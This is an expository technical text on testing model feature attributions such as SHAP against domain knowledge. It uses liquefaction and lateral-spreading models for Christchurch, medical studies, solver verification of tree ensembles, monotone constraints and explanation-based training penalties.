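The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, and this difference could be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a moderate benefit is possible, but not one that makes up for the whole loss. These were heat maps on written cases, and SHAP values for named features might work better. A SHAP plot would list age by name, whereas a clinician who sees bone or soft tissue highlighted on a heat map still has to guess that the model is using it to estimate the patient's age.

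## How can an attribution be tested against domain knowledge?

The clinicians who saw heat maps of biased models had no written expectation to compare the maps with. A test of an attribution should start with a written expectation. If the attribution conflicts with it, the test should then rule out possible causes, starting with the easiest to check.

The model also has to predict well enough to be worth explaining, and *Spectral Model Explainer* (Ribeiro, Melquiades and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking this first. One of the paper's neural networks classified only 44% of soil samples correctly, while always choosing the more common class would have been right for about 70%. Attributions for such a model may be faithful to how it makes predictions, but they aren't evidence about soil.

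### Write down the expectations

Before anyone opens a plot, an expert writes down the expected sign, shape and rough size of each feature's effect, with a confidence. For a model of lateral spreading, the list might look like this (the confidences are invented):

| Feature | Expected sign and shape | Expected size | Confidence in the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak ground acceleration (PGA) | Risk never falls as PGA rises at a given site | Large in loose, wet sand, small in clay | 99% |
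| Groundwater depth | Risk falls with depth | Ten centimetres should hardly matter | 95% |
| Distance to the river | Risk falls, then levels off | Large near the bank | 90% |
| Elevation | Risk probably falls, because higher ground tends to be drier and denser | Unknown | 60% |

The expectations have to take the model's other features into account, as the example of breakfast and blood glucose showed. When a plot disagrees with an expectation, the response should depend on how confident the expectation was. Confidence is low for elevation, so a conflict there is a reason to reconsider the expectation. It is high for PGA, so a conflict there is a reason to look for an error.

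A written list also lets reviewers count how many predictions match the model. If an expert predicts ten signs, random guessing would match nine or more only about 1% of the time.

Attributions pass much more easily when people judge them after seeing the results. *Machine Learning–Based Detection of Prophylactic Indication Mentions for Stress-Related Mucosal Disease* compared a text classifier's ten most important words with a clinical guideline. Two words matched directly and seven indirectly, and the tenth, "meniscus injury", was labelled "indirect/artifact". No word failed outright, but almost any word could fit a category as loose as "indirect". In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians rated SHAP explanations they had already seen and gave average scores of 3.6 to 4.6 on seven questions. The paper treats this only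 as a preliminary check of usability.

### Compare three views of the trend

The SHAP dependence plot shows whether the model's trend has the expected sign and shape. But its dots belong to different cases, whose other features also differ. Suppose a model multiplies PGA by a score for how loose the soil is, so that more shaking never lowers the risk at any site. The baseline is a site with 0.3 g and a looseness of 10. For a site with 0.4 g and a looseness of 20, PGA gets a SHAP value of

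$$\tfrac12(0.1\times10+0.1\times20)=1.5$$

A site with 0.5 g and a looseness of 2 gets only ½(0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 2) = 1.2. If strongly shaken sites tend to have denser soil, the plot can slope downwards even though the model is physically correct. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that, in general, intuitive readings of SHAP plots rely on assumptions about the model, and proposes giving readers a card with each explanation to help them judge whether those assumptions hold.

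An individual response curve removes this ambiguity. The analyst takes one real site, changes only its PGA in small steps and records the model's output. Kumar drew 120 such curves for PGA and used the share that never fell as a measure of physical consistency. SHAP can't cause a fall in these curves because they are computed without it. But changing one input alone can give the model impossible combinations, such as deep snow on a hot day.

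Accumulated local effects (ALE) largely avoid impossible combinations by moving each case only a short way. The analyst divides the range of feature $j$ into narrow intervals with edges $z_0,z_1,\dots$ and calculates

$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(z_K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\,\text{in interval}\,k}\bigl[f(z_k,x_{i,-j})-f(z_{k-1},x_{i,-j})\bigr]$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of cases in interval $k$, and $x_{i,-j}$ is the other features of case $i$. For a site between 0.40 and 0.42 g, for example, the bracket is the change in output when PGA goes from 0.40 to 0.42 g and the other features stay fixed. Averaging these changes within each interval and adding up the averages gives the curve.

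An average can hide violations at individual sites. If an extra 0.1 g raises the log-odds by 0.5 at 70% of sites and lowers them by 0.2 at the other 30%, the ALE curve still rises by 0.29. Only the individual curves show that the model is wrong at 30% of the sites.

All three views are worth checking for every feature on the list, including low-ranked ones. In one prediction that Kumar examined, groundwater depth violated the physical rule he was testing, yet SHAP ranked it last of the four features, with a contribution of −0.12.

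### Count the cases behind the trend

If a response curve does contradict the expected direction, the next step is to check how many training cases lie in that region and what their outcomes were. With 6 failures among 10 sites, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 31% to 83%, which is compatible with almost any trend. The uncertainty is even greater when the sites are neighbours, so it is safer to count separate districts or earthquakes than individual sites.

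If the raw failure rate falls as peak ground acceleration (PGA) increases, the model probably learned the reversal from that association. If the raw rate rises but the model's curve falls, the reversal comes from how the model combines PGA with other features. A large number of cases rules out sparse data as the cause, but not a confounder that affects all the cases.

### Repeat the analysis

SHAP rankings can differ between runs on the same model, and equally accurate models can have different trends. The analyst should change one thing at a time, starting with the background sample, then the random seed used in training, then the type of model. If the results change only with the background sample, the instability is in the explanation. If retraining with a new seed changes the trend, the data are not enough to determine its direction. A trend that appears in every type of model probably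 comes from the data.

*Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* gives explicit criteria for stability. It drew 100 bootstrap samples, which are random samples with replacement, from the records of 165 children. A feature counted as stable if it met three conditions:

- It was among the top ten in at least 90% of the samples.
- The standard deviation of its mean absolute SHAP value was less than 30% of the average.
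- Its direction was the same in at least 85% of the samples.

The five most important features passed easily, keeping the same direction in 94 to 99% of samples. But resampling cannot reveal a bias that affects the whole dataset. If doctors had ordered a blood test mainly for the sickest children, nearly every bootstrap sample would have the same bias.

### Add features that cannot matter

A negative control is a feature that has no real relationship with the target. The simplest is a copy of a real feature with its values shuffled across cases. The analyst retrains the model with such copies included and checks where they rank. With 19 copies, a useless feature would outrank all of them only about 5% of the time, because each of the 20 features is about equally likely to rank first. BorutaSHAP automates this kind of comparison but requires repeated retraining, as Zheng and Raskutti (2026)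 note in *MinShap*.

A shuffled copy is too weak a control for a map variable such as PGA. Real shaking varies smoothly across a city, so a model can use it to tell districts apart, and shuffling destroys that smoothness. A stricter control is an equally smooth artificial map, such as the real map rotated around the city centre. If the rotated map is almost as useful to the model as the real one, the model may be using PGA mainly as a marker of location.

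Scoring higher than the controls shows that a feature carries information about the target, but not that it has a causal effect. For example, the number of bug reports in the subscription data would easily score higher than a shuffled copy of itself.

### Remove the feature and retrain

SHAP describes one trained model, while removing a feature and retraining, often called ablation, tests whether a new model can perform well without it. *Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes* (2026) draws this distinction for a model of the atmosphere.

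Zheng and Raskutti give an example in which Shapley values and ablation disagree. Three features form a causal chain that ends in the target, $X_1\to X_2\to X_3\to Y$. The first has a variance of 1, and each arrow adds independent noise with a variance of 1. Their value function assigns each set of features the variance of $Y$ that the best model can explain using that set.

| Feature | Shapley value | Explained variance lost by removing it and retraining |
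|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 2/6 | 0 |
| $X_2$ | 5/6 | 0 |
| $X_3$ | 11/6 | 1 |

$X_3$ contains everything the other two reveal about the target, so a retrained model can do without either of them. They still have positive Shapley values because they help when $X_3$ is not yet known. (Ordinary SHAP with independent filling would give them nothing if the model used only $X_3$.)

Zheng and Raskutti propose replacing Shapley's average over orders with the minimum, which gives 0, 0 and 1 here. Their method, MinShap, assumes that a feature that adds nothing in one context still adds nothing when more features are known. They show that this holds if the target causes none of the features and a standard technical condition is met. Medical data often break MinShap's assumption. In the breakfast example, carbohydrate is useless on its own, so MinShap would mark it as redundant, although removing it would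 make the diagnosis less accurate.

If accuracy hardly changes after ablation, the original model may still have relied on the feature, as with the two identical thermometers. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) warns of the same problem in models of students' learning. Removing close substitutes together helps address this. A large loss of accuracy shows that the feature was informative, but the feature may still be a proxy.

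The remaining features need checking again after retraining, because the distortion may have moved to them. In the Austrian landslide experiment, leaving out land cover made steep slopes look less dangerous than they were.

### Test on other places and periods

The ablation is most informative when the test data are whole districts, hospitals or years left out of training. If a feature improves predictions for randomly chosen test cases but worsens them for new districts, it probably encodes something specific to the training districts. For Christchurch, the other Canterbury earthquakes could be the held-out test data.

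Passing such a test is limited evidence, because a new hospital may position sick patients in the same way as the old one. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) also cautions that an improvement on one shifted dataset may not carry over to other plausible shifts in the same field.

### Measure agreement with experts

Ribeiro and colleagues score explanations of spectra, which record a sample's signal at hundreds of energies. From the known emission lines of chemical elements and radioactive decay series, they labelled each zone of the spectrum as plausible or implausible for the task. They then ranked the zones by importance and calculated the share of plausible zones among the top $k$:

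$$\text{agreement}(k)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf 1[z_i\ \text{is plausible}]$$

The term $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the third of four ranked zones is implausible and the rest are plausible, the agreement is 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.75 at depths 1 to 4. This score should be compared with the average for a random ranking, which is 0.6 if 12 of 20 zones are plausible.

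Ribeiro and colleagues' method, SMX, replaces whole zones with typical values and measures how the output changes. They compared it with SHAP on eight datasets. The two methods agreed with the experts about equally for a linear model, but SHAP agreed less than SMX for support vector machines (p = 0.046) and neural networks (p = 0.016). Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that SMX has an advantage, because it can select only from zones that experts defined.

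For the neural networks, however, SHAP was the more faithful method (p = 0.009). Masking the zones it ranked highest changed the output more than masking those that SMX ranked highest. Some of these networks predicted poorly and may have relied on background noise. A low agreement score can therefore reflect a real flaw in the model, and choosing the explanation method with the highest score could hide that flaw.

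Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, treat the expert's list as a hypothesis $h$, such as "sex and ticket class are the relevant features" for survival on the Titanic. They run the explanation method repeatedly on one case and calculate the weight of evidence:

$$\text{woe}=\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}-\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0},\qquad p_0=\frac{1}{2^{r}}$$

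Here $\hat p$ is the share of runs whose top features are exactly those in the hypothesis, $p_0$ is the prior probability and $r$ is the number of features in the hypothesis. With two features, $p_0$ is ¼. If 40 of 50 runs select exactly those two, the weight is log 4 − log ⅓ ≈ 2.5, which favours the hypothesis.

For 50 passengers, the weight for LIME was always positive, and it was infinite for 27 of them. SHAP gave the same answer on every run, so its weight was +∞ for 23 passengers and −∞ for 27. Here the measure adds nothing to the count of 23 matches out of 50. The mismatches are not necessarily errors, because sex and class may matter most overall while age matters more for a particular child.

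The prior also fits the test poorly. It is the probability that two given features are both relevant, regardless of the others, but the test requires a method to select exactly those two. Seven features make 21 possible pairs, so a method that picked the right pair in 10 of 50 runs would do so about four times as often as chance. The formula would still give it −0.29, which counts as evidence against the hypothesis. Conti and colleagues allow for other priors and suggest giving credit for partial matches. Their feature selection also ignores signs, so a model in which shaking protects the ground could get a perfect score for finding shaking relevant.

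### Measure agreement between explanations

Guillén and Frias-Martinez (2026), in *Enhancing SHAP Explainability for Diagnostic and Prognostic ML Models in Alzheimer's Disease*, trained four models to diagnose patients' current stage and four to predict their stage four years later. They compared the models' SHAP results using several measures, including these:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)}\qquad\qquad J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

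In Spearman's $\rho$, $m$ is the number of features and $d_j$ is the difference between feature $j$'s two ranks. The Jaccard overlap $J$ compares two short lists, $A$ and $B$. Two top-ten lists that share seven features have an overlap of 7/13, or 0.54.

Between the diagnosis and prognosis models, $\rho$ ranged from 0.39 to 0.91 in the results table, although the abstract gives 0.61 to 0.94. Sign consistency, the share of features whose average SHAP value has the same sign in both models, was 100%. These comparisons cover only features that both models use, so a feature used by only one model doesn't lower the scores.

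The sign of a feature's average SHAP value is a poor measure of the direction of its effect. In a linear model, the SHAP values $w_j(x_j-\bar x_j)$ average zero over the background data, whatever the sign of $w_j$. A nonzero average reflects how the explained patients differ from the background patients. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) defines "sign consistency" as the share of cases whose SHAP value has the majority sign. For a symmetrically distributed feature in a linear model, this share is about 50%, even though the direction of the effect never changes.

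*Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes* describes a better measure, which links each SHAP value to the feature's own deviation from its mean:

$$M_j=\text{average of }\operatorname{sign}(x_j-\bar x_j)\times\phi_j$$

In a linear model, $M_j$ equals $w_j$ times the average absolute deviation, so it has the sign of the weight. Comparing the sign of $M_j$ with the expert's list is a quick screen for reversed trends, but it can miss a dip in the middle of a curve.

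Guillén and Frias-Martinez warn that stability may reflect how people collected the data. One of their features, PACKET, identifies the type of form used at a patient's visit. It has nothing to do with the disease, but could be stable across models because clinics used the forms consistently. (In their results table, its share of the total attribution was at most 8% for diagnosis and zero for prognosis.) The same concern applies to some of the features they group as genetic, which record whether a patient's genetic data are available through a research consortium, because who gets tested may depend on the clinic and the year.

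### What a confidence interval covers

Researchers often report a mean absolute SHAP value without any uncertainty. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows how to calculate a confidence interval for it. The paper defines the SHAP value $\phi_j(X)$ using the true average outcome for each combination of features, $\mu_0(x)=E[Y\mid X=x]$, rather than one trained model's predictions. The quantity of interest is $\theta=E|\phi_j(X)|$ or $E[\phi_j(X)^2]$.

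Averaging the absolute or squared SHAP values of a trained model gives a biased answer. Suppose a feature is irrelevant, so its true SHAP value is always zero, but errors in the model give it values that scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors no longer cancel once they are squared or made positive, so the mean square is 0.01 and, if the errors are normally distributed, the mean absolute value is about 0.08. Explaining more cases with the same model would make these averages more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

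Whitehouse and colleagues correct the bias using pairs of cases. For the mean square, each pair $(X,Y)$ and $(X',Y')$ contributes

$$\hat\phi(X)^2+2\hat\phi(X)\bigl[\hat\psi(X,X')-\hat\phi(X)\bigr]+\hat\alpha(X')\bigl[Y'-\hat\mu(X')\bigr]$$

Here $\hat\phi$ is the estimated SHAP value, and $\hat\psi(X,X')$ is the SHAP calculation for $X$ with $X'$ as the only background case. The middle term corrects errors in the estimated SHAP values. The last term uses the model's prediction errors, with an estimated weight $\hat\alpha$, to correct errors in the model $\hat\mu$. Averaging over all pairs gives $\hat\theta$, and the 95% interval is

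$$\hat\theta\pm1.96\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is an estimate of the spread and $n$ is the number of cases. The mean absolute value needs an extra step because $|\phi|$ has a sharp corner at zero. The method replaces it with the smooth function $|\phi|\tanh(\beta|\phi|)$ and lets $\beta$ grow with the sample, so that the difference becomes negligible.

The intervals require independent cases, sufficiently accurate estimates of the unknown functions, and real data covering the combinations of feature values that SHAP creates. The snowmelt example doesn't meet the last condition. Neighbouring sites in Christchurch are not independent, so the interval there would probably be too narrow.

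Even a valid interval gives no information about mechanism, because $\mu_0$ describes the association in the population that produced the data. In Christchurch, that association can itself be in the wrong direction, and sampling four times as many sites would only halve the interval's width around the same misleading quantity. An interval for a mean absolute value also doesn't show the sign.

### Use language models to state expectations

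Language models can draft the list of expected signs before anyone sees the data or a SHAP plot. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) uses a prompt that names the task and one feature and allows only the answers "positive", "neutral" or "negative".

It is harder to check whether the answers are right. *Multi-level Diagnosis and Evaluation for Robust Tabular Feature Engineering* (2025) marks an answer as correct if it matches the sign of the covariance between the feature and the target in the data. This is the wrong standard for checking claims about mechanisms. In the subscription data, discounts are associated with fewer renewals, so a language model that correctly answered that discounts have a positive effect would be marked wrong.

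A language model may also have memorized a well-known dataset. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* warns that nearly identical answers across samples could come from domain knowledge or memorization. *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?* (2026) tested where the useful information comes from by hiding the names of the dataset and target, then comparing real feature names with anonymous and shuffled ones. Real names substantially improved feature selection by Qwen-7B, a small language model, when the target was a number. The effect was smaller and less consistent when the target was a category.

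A language model's answers can also change from run to run. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes AutoElicit, which prompts a language model to answer as several different experts and combines the answers into a probability distribution for each coefficient. An expectation with a wide distribution could be listed with low confidence. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) keeps a causal claim only if five runs agree on it. This often discards true claims but makes the remaining ones more reliable, particularly those that rule out a causal link. It does not catch mistakes that the model makes every time.

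Language models have had mixed results when tested against human experts. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), language models answered questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. Their long answers were as similar to the experts' answers as the experts' answers were to each other. This suggests asking a model for supporting papers along with each expected sign, so that an expert can check the evidence.

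Language models seem less dependable as judges of finished explanations. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026), human experts agreed with half of one system's explanations on technical grounds, while a language-model judge agreed with only 11%. The judge also overrated another system's fluent but poorly justified explanations. *A Scientific Claim Stability Framework for Evaluating MRI Morphometry Pipelines* (2026) compared two language models with three human experts on 60 scientific claims. ChatGPT's plausibility ratings followed the experts' fairly well compared with the other ratings, but both models rated clarity too generously. The study recommends using language models to screen large numbers of claims, with human review as the reference.

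Comparing a language model's feature ranking with SHAP's is less useful, because a low correlation doesn't show which ranking is wrong, and neither ranking shows whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* made this comparison for 18 clinical features that predict death after a brain haemorrhage and found correlations of 0.32 to 0.47.

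If a model has learned something physically wrong, a clear narrative of its SHAP values written by a language model will make the error more convincing. In *NEURON* (2026), such narratives scored 0.79 for how well they made sense to readers, compared with 0.27 for the raw values, and they covered 94% of the total attribution.

Planted errors would better test how well a language model checks attributions. *SleuthBench* (2026) creates datasets with known answers, for example by shuffling one feature or adding a V-shaped effect to a feature whose trend ran in one direction. Researchers could reverse the trend in some SHAP plots, then count how many reversals a language model catches and how many sound plots it rejects.

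### Find the likely fault

The combination of results often points to a cause, though several causes can operate at once.

| Pattern of results | Likely fault | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| One SHAP value has an unexpected sign, but the response curve is right | Explainer: the baseline doesn't suit the question | Choose a relevant comparison group |
| The SHAP trend is wrong, but response curves and ALE are right | Explainer: the plot compares cases whose other features differ | Plot groups of similar cases separately |
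| A feature has SHAP values, but all its response curves are flat | Explainer: the value function credits a correlated feature | Recalculate with independent filling |
| Response curves are wrong only for combinations that never occur | Model: nothing in training constrained it there | Constrain the model or restrict its use |
| The trend changes when the model is retrained, but accuracy doesn't | Model: the data leave the direction open | Impose the known direction and compare accuracy |
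| Shuffled features rank as high as real ones | Model: it has learned little, or has fitted noise | Improve the model before interpreting it |
| Every model has the wrong trend, in a region with few cases | Data: too sparse | Collect independent cases there |
| Every model has the wrong trend, with many cases, and the feature stops helping in new districts | Data: a confounder, a proxy or biased sampling | Measure the missing variable, or observe the same places under other conditions |
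| The wrong trend disappears when one source of labels is left out | Data: wrong labels | Check those labels against independent records |
| A feature is unrelated to the target by itself but has a stable attribution in the model | Prior knowledge: the expectation ignored a suppressor | Name the feature it corrects and revise the expectation |
| The conflict persists with new data, independent labels and adjustment for known confounders | Prior knowledge: incomplete or wrong | Run an experiment or find a natural one |

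The shaking trend in Christchurch matches three of the data rows because few sites are above 0.52 g, the labels between 0.43 and 0.47 g are doubtful, and a soil variable may be missing in both ranges. Checking the doubtful labels on the ground and comparing the same sites across earthquakes would help separate these causes.

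## Can physical rules be proved or imposed on the model itself?

SHAP plots and response curves cover only the cases someone chose to examine. For instance, Kumar's 120 response curves for peak ground acceleration (PGA) would not show a reversed trend that occurs only at another combination of groundwater depth, slope and distance to the river. Examining more cases narrows the gaps between tested combinations but cannot close them, because these features vary continuously.

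Tree models allow a complete check because their yes-or-no tests divide all possible sites into finitely many regions, and every site in a region gets the same score. Kumar checked his Christchurch models with a solver, a program that takes a list of logical and arithmetic conditions and either finds numbers that meet them all or proves that none exist. He found no violation of one physical rule when he tested it on a grid of 1.6 billion evenly spaced inputs, but the solver found a violation in 0.19 seconds. The grid missed it because the model broke the rule only between 2.500 and 2.505 kilometres from the nearest free face, a strip 5 metres wide, and the grid points were more than 16 metres apart.

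### From trees to a formula

Kumar explains the method with a model made of two small trees:

$$h_1=\begin{cases}0.3&\text{if }g<2.5\text{ and }p<0.42\\0.5&\text{if }g<2.5\text{ and }p\ge0.42\\-0.1&\text{if }g\ge2.5\text{ and }p<0.42\\0.05&\text{if }g\ge2.5\text{ and }p\ge0.42\end{cases}\qquad h_2=\begin{cases}0.2&\text{if }\ell<1\\-0.3&\text{if }\ell\ge1\end{cases}$$

Here $g$ is groundwater depth in metres, $p$ is PGA as a fraction of gravity, and $\ell$ is the distance to a free face in kilometres. The outputs are in log-odds, so the model predicts lateral spreading when $h_1+h_2$ is positive.

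Suppose the model should never predict spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 metres. An exact rule like this is called a specification. To check it, Kumar has the solver search for a site that breaks the rule, with $g>5$ and $h_1+h_2>0$. At that depth, $h_1$ can only be −0.1 or 0.05. With a PGA of at least 0.42 g and a free face less than a kilometre away, the total is 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25, which gives a probability of 56%. A site with groundwater at 5.5 metres, a PGA of 0.45 g and a free face 500 metres away is one counterexample. If the solver had proved that no such site exists, the rule would hold for every possible input.

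Kumar's full XGBoost model works the same way, with 100 trees and 2,380 end points. He ran each counterexample through the actual model to check that the formula matched it.

Monotonicity takes longer to check because the check compares two inputs that differ only in PGA. For one model, this took 480 seconds. But the model's score is the sum of its trees' outputs, so if no tree's output falls as PGA rises, the score can't fall either. Checking the 100 trees separately took 0.6 seconds. If a tree fails this check, the model may still follow the rule, because a rise in another tree's output may offset the fall.

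### Four rules for Christchurch

Kumar wrote four specifications for models trained on the 7,291 Christchurch sites. The features were groundwater depth, distance to a free face, slope and PGA.

| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Water table | Never predict spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 metres |
| Shaking | Never lower the risk when PGA rises and nothing else changes |
| Distance | Never predict spreading more than 2.5 kilometres from a free face if PGA is below 0.35 g |
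| Flat ground | The same as the distance rule, but only where the slope is under 0.1% |

He then checked five models, some of which had monotone constraints, which force the score to move in one direction as a feature rises. The constrained XGBoost model had them for every feature except slope, and the fully constrained EBM had them for all four features.

| Model | Test accuracy | Water table | Shaking | Distance | Flat ground |
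|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | 82.5% | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| XGBoost, monotone | 69.3% | Violated | Proved | Violated | Violated |
| EBM, unconstrained | 80.1% | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| EBM, monotone in PGA | 70.5% | Violated | Proved | Violated | Violated |
| EBM, fully constrained | 67.2% | Violated | Proved | Proved | Proved |

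The violations differ greatly in size. The unconstrained XGBoost model broke the distance rule only in the 5-metre strip, where it gave the solver's counterexample a probability of 54%. It would have passed with a limit of 2.51 kilometres. The fully constrained EBM failed the water-table rule by giving a probability of 50.3% to a site with groundwater at 5.003 metres and a free face 3 metres away. The unconstrained EBM gave a similar site 84%, which is a more serious error. The flat-ground rule also adds little to the count of violations, because any model that breaks it also breaks the distance rule.

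Kumar trained 33 variants, changing settings such as the depth and number of trees. None combined more than 80% accuracy with full compliance. The unconstrained variants reached 74 to 84% accuracy, and the constrained ones 67 to 71%. The shaking rule was the only one he checked on all 33, using the 120 response curves. That check was enough to rule out the variants above 80%, because a single falling curve violates the rule. He checked five models against all four rules, and none satisfied them all, whatever its accuracy.

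### A violation that a waterfall plot hides

One counterexample to the water-table rule shows what an engineer could miss in a SHAP plot. The unconstrained XGBoost model predicts spreading there with 91% confidence, and these are the SHAP values:

| Feature | Value | SHAP value (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to a free face | 1.21 km | +1.67 |
| PGA | 0.51 g | +0.61 |
| Slope | 4.86% | +0.52 |
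| Groundwater depth | 5.65 m | −0.12 |

Kumar expects an engineer to read this as a steep, strongly shaken site close to a free face and find the prediction reasonable. Groundwater ranks last, although its depth makes the prediction a violation.

SHAP correctly gave groundwater a small value, because the model hardly took groundwater into account. If the other contributions stayed the same, groundwater would have had to contribute about −2.4 to bring the probability below 50%. The model's fault is that this large negative contribution is missing, so someone who only checks whether the longest bars make sense won't find it.

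The plot does contain a warning, though, because a contribution of +1.67 is suspicious for a free face as far away as 1.21 kilometres. An engineer who compared every bar with a written expectation of its sign and size might have noticed both problems. But someone would first have had to choose this input from all the possible ones, which a solver can do.

### Monotone constraints

The usual way to impose the direction of a feature's effect is to constrain the model during training. If the constraint is that the score must not fall as peak ground acceleration (PGA) rises, XGBoost rejects any split on PGA that would give the higher-PGA side a lower score, and it limits later splits so that they can't undo this.

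A monotonicity constraint fixes the direction of an effect but not its size. The two-tree model already gets the directions right, since its score never rises with groundwater depth or distance and never falls with PGA, but it still predicts spreading at a groundwater depth of 5.5 metres. Kumar's monotone models fail the water-table rule for the same reason.

Threshold rules can be enforced more simply by overriding the output, which Kumar mentions as a possible extension. A program could cap the score at zero wherever groundwater is deeper than 5 metres and wherever the distance rule applies. Adding these caps to the monotone XGBoost model would satisfy all four rules without breaking the shaking rule. The distance cap would probably reduce accuracy very little, because only four training sites lie in that region and none of them spread. However, a cap hides a fault without correcting what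 the model learned, and a site at 4.99 metres could still get a high score.

Applying the shaking rule alone, which constrains PGA, lowered the EBM's accuracy by 9.6 points. Constraining the other three features as well lowered it by another 3.3 points.

Constraints often reduce performance much less than this. They did not reduce it at all in the prostate cancer study by Vallon and colleagues. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) compared constrained and unconstrained models on five public datasets about loans and bankruptcies. The constraints lowered AUC by between roughly zero and 2.9% of its original value. The loss was negligible on the two largest datasets and greatest for Polish companies, where Koklev constrained 41 of 64 features and had only 7,352 training cases. For those companies, the constraints harmed the predicted probabilities more than the ranking, raising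 squared error by about 13%.

The constraints reduce performance only slightly, partly because Koklev checked each direction against the training data and left a feature unconstrained if the evidence was mixed. In Christchurch, by contrast, the constraint was added because the data point in the opposite direction.

### Editing the curves of an EBM

An expert can also edit an EBM after training, because its curves and tables are lists of scores. Hsiao and colleagues edited the curves for groundwater depth, PGA and river distance. They left the elevation curve unchanged because elevation has no clear direct effect on spreading and may stand in for soil type or closeness to a river.

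For groundwater, they took 100 points along the learned curve and discarded the ones that looked physically wrong, at depths below 0.7 metres and between 1.0 and 1.5 metres. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the rest:

$$f(x)=\frac{c}{1+e^{-a(x-b)}}+d$$

This curve moves in one direction and levels off at both ends, so extreme depths can't dominate a prediction. They treated PGA the same way. The S-shape fitted river distance badly, so they drew a step by hand, with a high score near the river and a low one further away.

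Hsiao and colleagues edited the tables for pairs of features differently. They added the two features' edited curves together, rescaled the sum to the range of the original table, and replaced only the cells that differed from the rescaled sum by more than 40% of that range. For groundwater and PGA, this changed about 12% of the cells.

Test accuracy fell from 80% to 75%, and AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. Kumar reports an accuracy loss of about 10 points, which doesn't match these figures. False alarms rose from 6.9% to 12.2% of the test sites, while missed cases fell slightly, from 13.2% to 12.8%. The editing corrected the predictions for 56 test sites but made them wrong for 109, including 78 that had not spread.

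One of the predictions that the editing made wrong is for the site 90 metres from the river. The original EBM had classified this site correctly, but only by treating strong shaking as a sign of safety. The editing changed the contribution of river distance and PGA there from −3.7 to +3.2, and the model now wrongly predicts spreading. Hsiao and colleagues still prefer the new explanation because it agrees with physics.

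Their method does not guarantee that the edited model obeys the shaking rule. They judged the result from SHAP plots, in which PGA's contributions now rise with PGA. But they did not edit the table for elevation and PGA, which had influenced the original predictions most, so more shaking may still lower the score at some elevations. A solver could check whether it does. The replaced cells also repeat effects that the separate curves already contain, and they did not retrain the rest of the model to fit the new curves. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from how they made the repair, not from the physics they imposed.

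### Penalising the wrong explanation

Most neural networks have no separate curves to edit, but a penalty during training can discourage them from using a feature. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let an expert mark inputs as irrelevant and then minimised

$$L=\text{prediction error}+\lambda\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Bigr)^2$$

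The loss also includes a standard penalty on large weights. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the expert has marked feature $d$ as irrelevant for case $n$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. The derivative measures how sensitive the output is to the feature, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes that sensitivity.

They tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network classified only 55% of the test images correctly. With the penalty on the squares, accuracy rose to about 96%, the level for normal digits.

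A model of ground failure should use PGA, and its score should not fall as PGA rises. This calls for a penalty on negative slopes only, such as $\lambda\sum_n\max(0,-\partial f/\partial p)^2$, where $f$ is the model's score and $p$ is PGA. Ross and colleagues suggest penalties on direction as future work. Such a penalty acts only at the training cases, so it doesn't guarantee the right direction for inputs between them. It also can't be transferred directly to XGBoost, because XGBoost's output changes only in jumps and its slope is zero almost everywhere. *SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes first experiments with a SHAP-based penalty on a tree model, but the penalty was meant to make attributions stable and easy to interpret, not physically correct.

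Recent results suggest that penalising a model's explanations may change the explanations more than the model. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained networks to recognise items of clothing on photographic backgrounds. They added shortcuts that predicted the item during training: a coloured square, a particular kind of background, or a tint over the whole image. The penalties raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy on images with random shortcuts rose by at most 1.6 points, even though the researchers chose each penalty's strength to maximise that accuracy. The penalties acted on the network's gradients, and SHAP explanations improved less than gradient-based ones.

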